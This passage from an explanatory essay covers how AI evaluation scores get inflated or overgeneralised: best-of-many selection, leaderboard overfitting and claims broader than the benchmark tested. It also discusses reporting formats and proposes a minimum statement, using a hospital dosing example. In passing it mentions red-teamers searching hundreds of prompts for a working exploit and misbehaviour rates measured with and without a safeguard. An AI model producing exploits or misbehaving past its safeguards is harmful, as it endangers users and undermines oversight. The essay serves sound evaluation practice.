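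Repeated checking has the same effect. An evaluator who keeps adding questions until one model's lead is statistically significant can find such a lead even when the two models are equally good. If she checks ten times at equal intervals, her chance of a false positive is about 19%, rather than the 5% for a single check.

Some statisticians reject this reasoning because they hold that the evidence lies entirely in the data observed, so it doesn't matter what the evaluator would have done had the results been different. The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because both sides need the nine scores that the evaluator left out. A Bayesian who sees all ten scores, and expects the settings to perform alike, will also adjust the 53% down towards the other nine.

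Mayo discusses two kinds of selection in AI research. In "explanation hacking", a company has to justify an opaque model's decision, such as rating a loan applicant high-risk. It can search through the applicant's characteristics until it finds a few respectable ones that correlate with the decision, even if the real reason was race. In "fairness hacking", an auditor tries many protected groups and many measures of fairness until a difference appears or disappears. Either search would probably produce a convenient answer whether or not it was true.

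Mayo is less sure about leaderboards. The philosopher Ben Jantzen suggested to her that AI competitions encourage something like selective reporting, because contestants can adjust their entries to a public ranking. Mayo replied that organisers keep a hidden test set for the final result. The computer scientist Ben Recht was unworried because he doesn't see contestants climbing the public ranking with models that do badly on hidden data. His own mathematics implies that they could, and he admits he has no idea why they don't. Mayo notes that a paper he co-wrote often found statistically significant gaps between public and hidden scores, though the gaps may be small.

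Jantzen also argued that the benchmark's questions may not represent the cases in which people will use the models, a problem that hidden data can't solve. A hidden set of short English dosing questions would keep the hospital from being misled by a prompt that scored well by luck, but it wouldn't measure how well the model handles questions in Portuguese.

### When searching does no harm

Mayo accepts some searches. The police may compare DNA from a crime scene with a whole database and report the single match, because they know that somebody left the DNA and the method rarely matches the wrong person. Similarly, once doctors knew that thalidomide caused birth defects, researchers tried various animals until they found a rabbit that showed the effect. Their earlier failures cast no doubt on the rabbit result.

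A possibility claim about a model can work in the same way. Suppose a tester tries 500 prompts and one of them produces a working exploit. The 499 failures are no reason to doubt the success, because anyone can check the exploit by running it, and a model is very unlikely to write one by accident. Testers also have to search for prompts that show what a model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do, but calls for identical scoring.

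This defence covers the claim that at least one setting works, but not the highest score found in the search, which is inflated until someone measures that setting again on new questions. The defence also depends on disclosing how many prompts were tried. One success in 500 prompts and one success in two both show that success is possible, but they describe very different amounts of work for an attacker.

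Stating that a score is "the best of ten" isn't quite enough either. If the ten settings are equally good, the reader should subtract 3.1 points when their errors are independent and 2.2 when the errors are correlated at 0.5. She can't tell which applies without the other nine scores. In its guidance, the network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded, and why they chose the final one.

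### Claims wider than their evidence

Even a score reported without selection can be used to support too broad a claim. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), recommends asking what exactly the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. The brief considers three claims that a high score might support.

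1. The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. The brief finds this mostly supported.
2. The model can answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences generally. This needs more evidence, such as questions from medicine or engineering and questions without a list of options.
3. The model can reason in general. This is largely unsupported, because GPQA doesn't test reasoning outside science or show that its scores track other measures of reasoning.

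Each claim covers a larger population of tasks than the last, but the evidence is the same. The hospital's supplier would make the same mistake if it moved from "2% harmful errors on short English questions" to "safe for answering dosing questions" and then to "safe for clinical use".

Salaudeen and colleagues sort the possible gaps into five kinds of validity. Two concern the population directly. Content validity is whether the test covers all the relevant cases, and external validity is whether its results hold in other settings. The other three concern agreement with an established standard, whether the test measures the intended concept, and the consequences of using the score. The researchers describe their ratings of GPQA as subjective. They are generous to the first claim when they say that the questions mirror a real-world setting, because few scientists give an assistant four possible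 answers along with their problem.

The brief proposes that regulators require developers to explain which claims their evaluations are meant to support, and why the evaluations support them, before releasing a system for critical uses such as healthcare. This would make the developer, who knows what was tested, responsible for justifying the claims.

### What reporting formats require

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for such statements, and they differ in how much they require about the population.

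In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of "constraints on generality". In it, researchers define the population to which they expect their result to apply, covering participants, materials, procedure and historical period, and justify that choice. If another laboratory fails to get the result within that population, the failure counts against the original claim, whereas a failure outside it shows a limit on how far the result generalizes.

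Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019, brought similar information to machine learning. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and lists its intended uses, its out-of-scope uses, and the groups and conditions that might affect performance. It gives results for those groups separately and in combination, which was a large advance on a single accuracy figure. But the format suited models with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. A developer can't list every group and condition that matters for a general chatbot, and the format doesn't require developers to report how much of actual use each one accounts for, which readers would need to combine the separate rates into an overall rate.

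NIST, the US standards institute, released draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The international network still cited the draft in July, and no final version appears to have followed. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. One practice is headed "Report Qualified Claims", as The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes. The network's guidance, which builds on the draft, adds that test conditions should resemble actual use as far as practical. In November NIST opened a second draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people do things.

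Kaur's template for red-team results is the most demanding. A developer would fill in 22 fields for each model and each category of harm, including the number of trials, the number of harmful answers, how many answers the tester generated per prompt, and the distance between the test prompts and each part of the deployment population. The developer must also say how strong the evidence needs to be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. She then needs evidence that favours the safer hypothesis by 100 to 1. If no answers are harmful, it takes 915 prompts to favour a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by that much, and 9,204 to favour 0.05% over 0.1%.

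| Format | What it requires about the population |
|---|---|
| Constraints on generality (2017) | The population to which the result should apply, with reasons |
| Model cards (2019) | Intended and excluded uses, with results by group and condition |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, 2026) | Claims qualified to fit the evaluation |
| Red-team template (2026) | Counts, unit of analysis and distance from each part of actual use |

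Kaur is optimistic in saying that the template needs only data a laboratory already holds. One field is for how often the procedure catches a model known to be dangerous, and another is for how often it flags an acceptable one, which Kaur admits is harder to estimate. A distance between two collections of text is also a poor substitute for a description of who is asking and why. The template is detailed, but it has no field for the harness, the safeguards or the period.

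### Current practice

Developers publish much less than this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the documents gave the correlation between related prompts. The review includes documents as old as the Claude 2 model card and has not yet been published in full, so it supports a general impression better than a precise figure.

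On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI clearly explained how testers chose the tasks behind its misbehaviour rates, but it mentioned the mixed harness settings for ARC-AGI-3 only in a footnote. A report should also state how many tasks each rate is based on. Astra's misbehaviour rate was 2.4% without the AutoReview safeguard and 1.8% with it. If each figure came from 500 tasks, the difference would be 12 failures against 9, which could easily be chance. If each came from 50,000, it would be 1,200 against 900 and almost certainly real.

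Evaluators outside the laboratories have similar habits. DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, comes from the company Scale AI and the NIST centre behind AI 800-2, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models are "generally 50% accurate" on questions with both harmless and harmful applications, and that the best reach about 67%. The 50% figure depends on two populations, the 600 questions experts chose and the roughly 30 models Scale tested. Adding ten weak models would lower it without changing the danger. The 67% figure is the best of about 30 results, so it is probably slightly too high. Scale's research lead said the team also wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. Accuracy alone doesn't measure that, because the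 gain depends on what novices could do without the model and whether they can use its answers.

OpenAI's study of deployment simulation is a better example because it reports misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, names the models and months, and lists the users and products it left out. Developers can evidently describe a deployment population publicly if they choose to.

### A minimum statement

Eight items are enough to let a reader work out what a rate refers to. This is how they might look for Model A in the original hospital group:

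| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version and harness | Model A, January release, in the hospital group's app, with no filter |
| Population and period | All staff requests through the app in its first year |
| Sampling | 1,000 requests drawn at random from the app's log, which omits deleted conversations |
| Unit | One answer |
| Scoring | Two pharmacists mark each answer, and an error is harmful if following it could injure a patient |
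| Summary reported | Average over all requests, with one setting tried |
| Uncertainty | 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 3.4% to 6.0% for sampling error only |
| Uses not covered | Public chatbots on staff phones, and long conversations in other languages (only four checked) |

The system version should include the provider, the company whose computers run the model. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money. If a language model does the scoring, the report should state how often its scores agreed with people's on a representative sample. The summary should state how many settings were tried and whether a task counts as solved when any one of several attempts succeeds.

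Now suppose that the supplier's brochure says, "Model A makes harmful errors only 2% of the time." With the population filled in, this could become any of three claims:

| Kind of claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Uniform setting | On the same 1,000 short English test questions, with one fixed prompt, Model A made a harmful error on 20 (2.0%, interval 1.3% to 3.1%) and Model B on 30 (3.0%, interval 2.1% to 4.3%). |
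| Deployment | In the hospital group's app over its first year, Model A made a harmful error in 45 of 1,000 answers drawn at random from the log (4.5%, interval 3.4% to 6.0%). |
| Worst stratum | On questions in languages other than English, the worst of three strata defined in advance, Model A made a harmful error in 15 of 100 answers (15%, interval 9% to 23%). |

Only the first claim contains the brochure's 2%, and that claim is now limited to "short English test questions", so a buyer with Portuguese-speaking staff can see that it doesn't cover them. The words "defined in advance" in the third claim also matter, because picking the worst of many small groups inflates that group's rate, just as picking the best of ten settings inflates the score.

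### Objections

The most practical objection is cost. If a pharmacist needs three minutes per answer, marking 1,000 answers takes 50 hours, and a small evaluator may have to repeat the marking for every new version. But the evaluator already knows most of the eight items, and writing them down takes little time. In a draft standard for AI documentation, NIST reports that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expect standard formats to reduce the effort of writing and reading such documents. An evaluator who can't afford a sample of real use can publish the uniform-setting claim and list everything else as not covered. The cost objection is stronger against deployment claims, where the methods are also unsettled. NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies (NIST, 2026).

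Users' privacy is a more serious difficulty. The hospital can publish each stratum's share without publishing any request, but a very small stratum may identify someone. If only one nurse writes long conversations in Portuguese, the error rate for that group describes her work. The usual solution is to withhold results for groups below a minimum size and report that they were withheld. This protects the nurse but also hides results for the kind of request most likely to go wrong, so someone bound by confidentiality still has to review them. Asking users for consent also changes the population, because those who agree may ask different things from those who refuse.

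Companies may object that their mix of traffic is a commercial secret. They can publish an error rate for each stratum instead. A hospital that knows Model A's error rates are 2%, 6% and 15% can weight them by its own shares of use, which are the ones it needs anyway. Evaluators also have good reasons to keep successful attacks and test questions private, since secrecy about the questions protects the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has a programme that tests models on data they have not seen before. An evaluator can still describe how she chose the questions, and nobody can interpret the score without knowing what kind of questions they were.

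Intervals and decimal places can make a shaky number look scientific. The interval for Model A's deployment rate, 3.4% to 6.0%, was correct for the first year's requests but useless as a forecast for the second, when the clinics opened abroad and the rate rose to 8.4%. Leaving the interval out would be worse, because "4.5%" alone looks more exact than "3.4% to 6.0%". It is better to state the interval together with the period it covers and the errors it includes.

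Finally, evaluators can report the eight items in the minimum statement for each claim and still publish a uniform score for buyers and journalists who want one number by which to rank models. The statement makes comparisons safer because readers can check that two scores come from the same setting. Evaluators could also adapt a method from health statistics that makes figures comparable while accounting for differences between populations. To compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations, health statisticians apply each country's death rates by age to the same standard population. Evaluators could similarly agree on a standard mix of requests.

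The choice of standard mix can determine which model ranks as safer, since Model A is safer than Model B at the mostly English hospital but not at the original one. A report that uses a standard mix should therefore also give the rate for each stratum, so that a hospital with different requests can recalculate the overall rates for its own mix.
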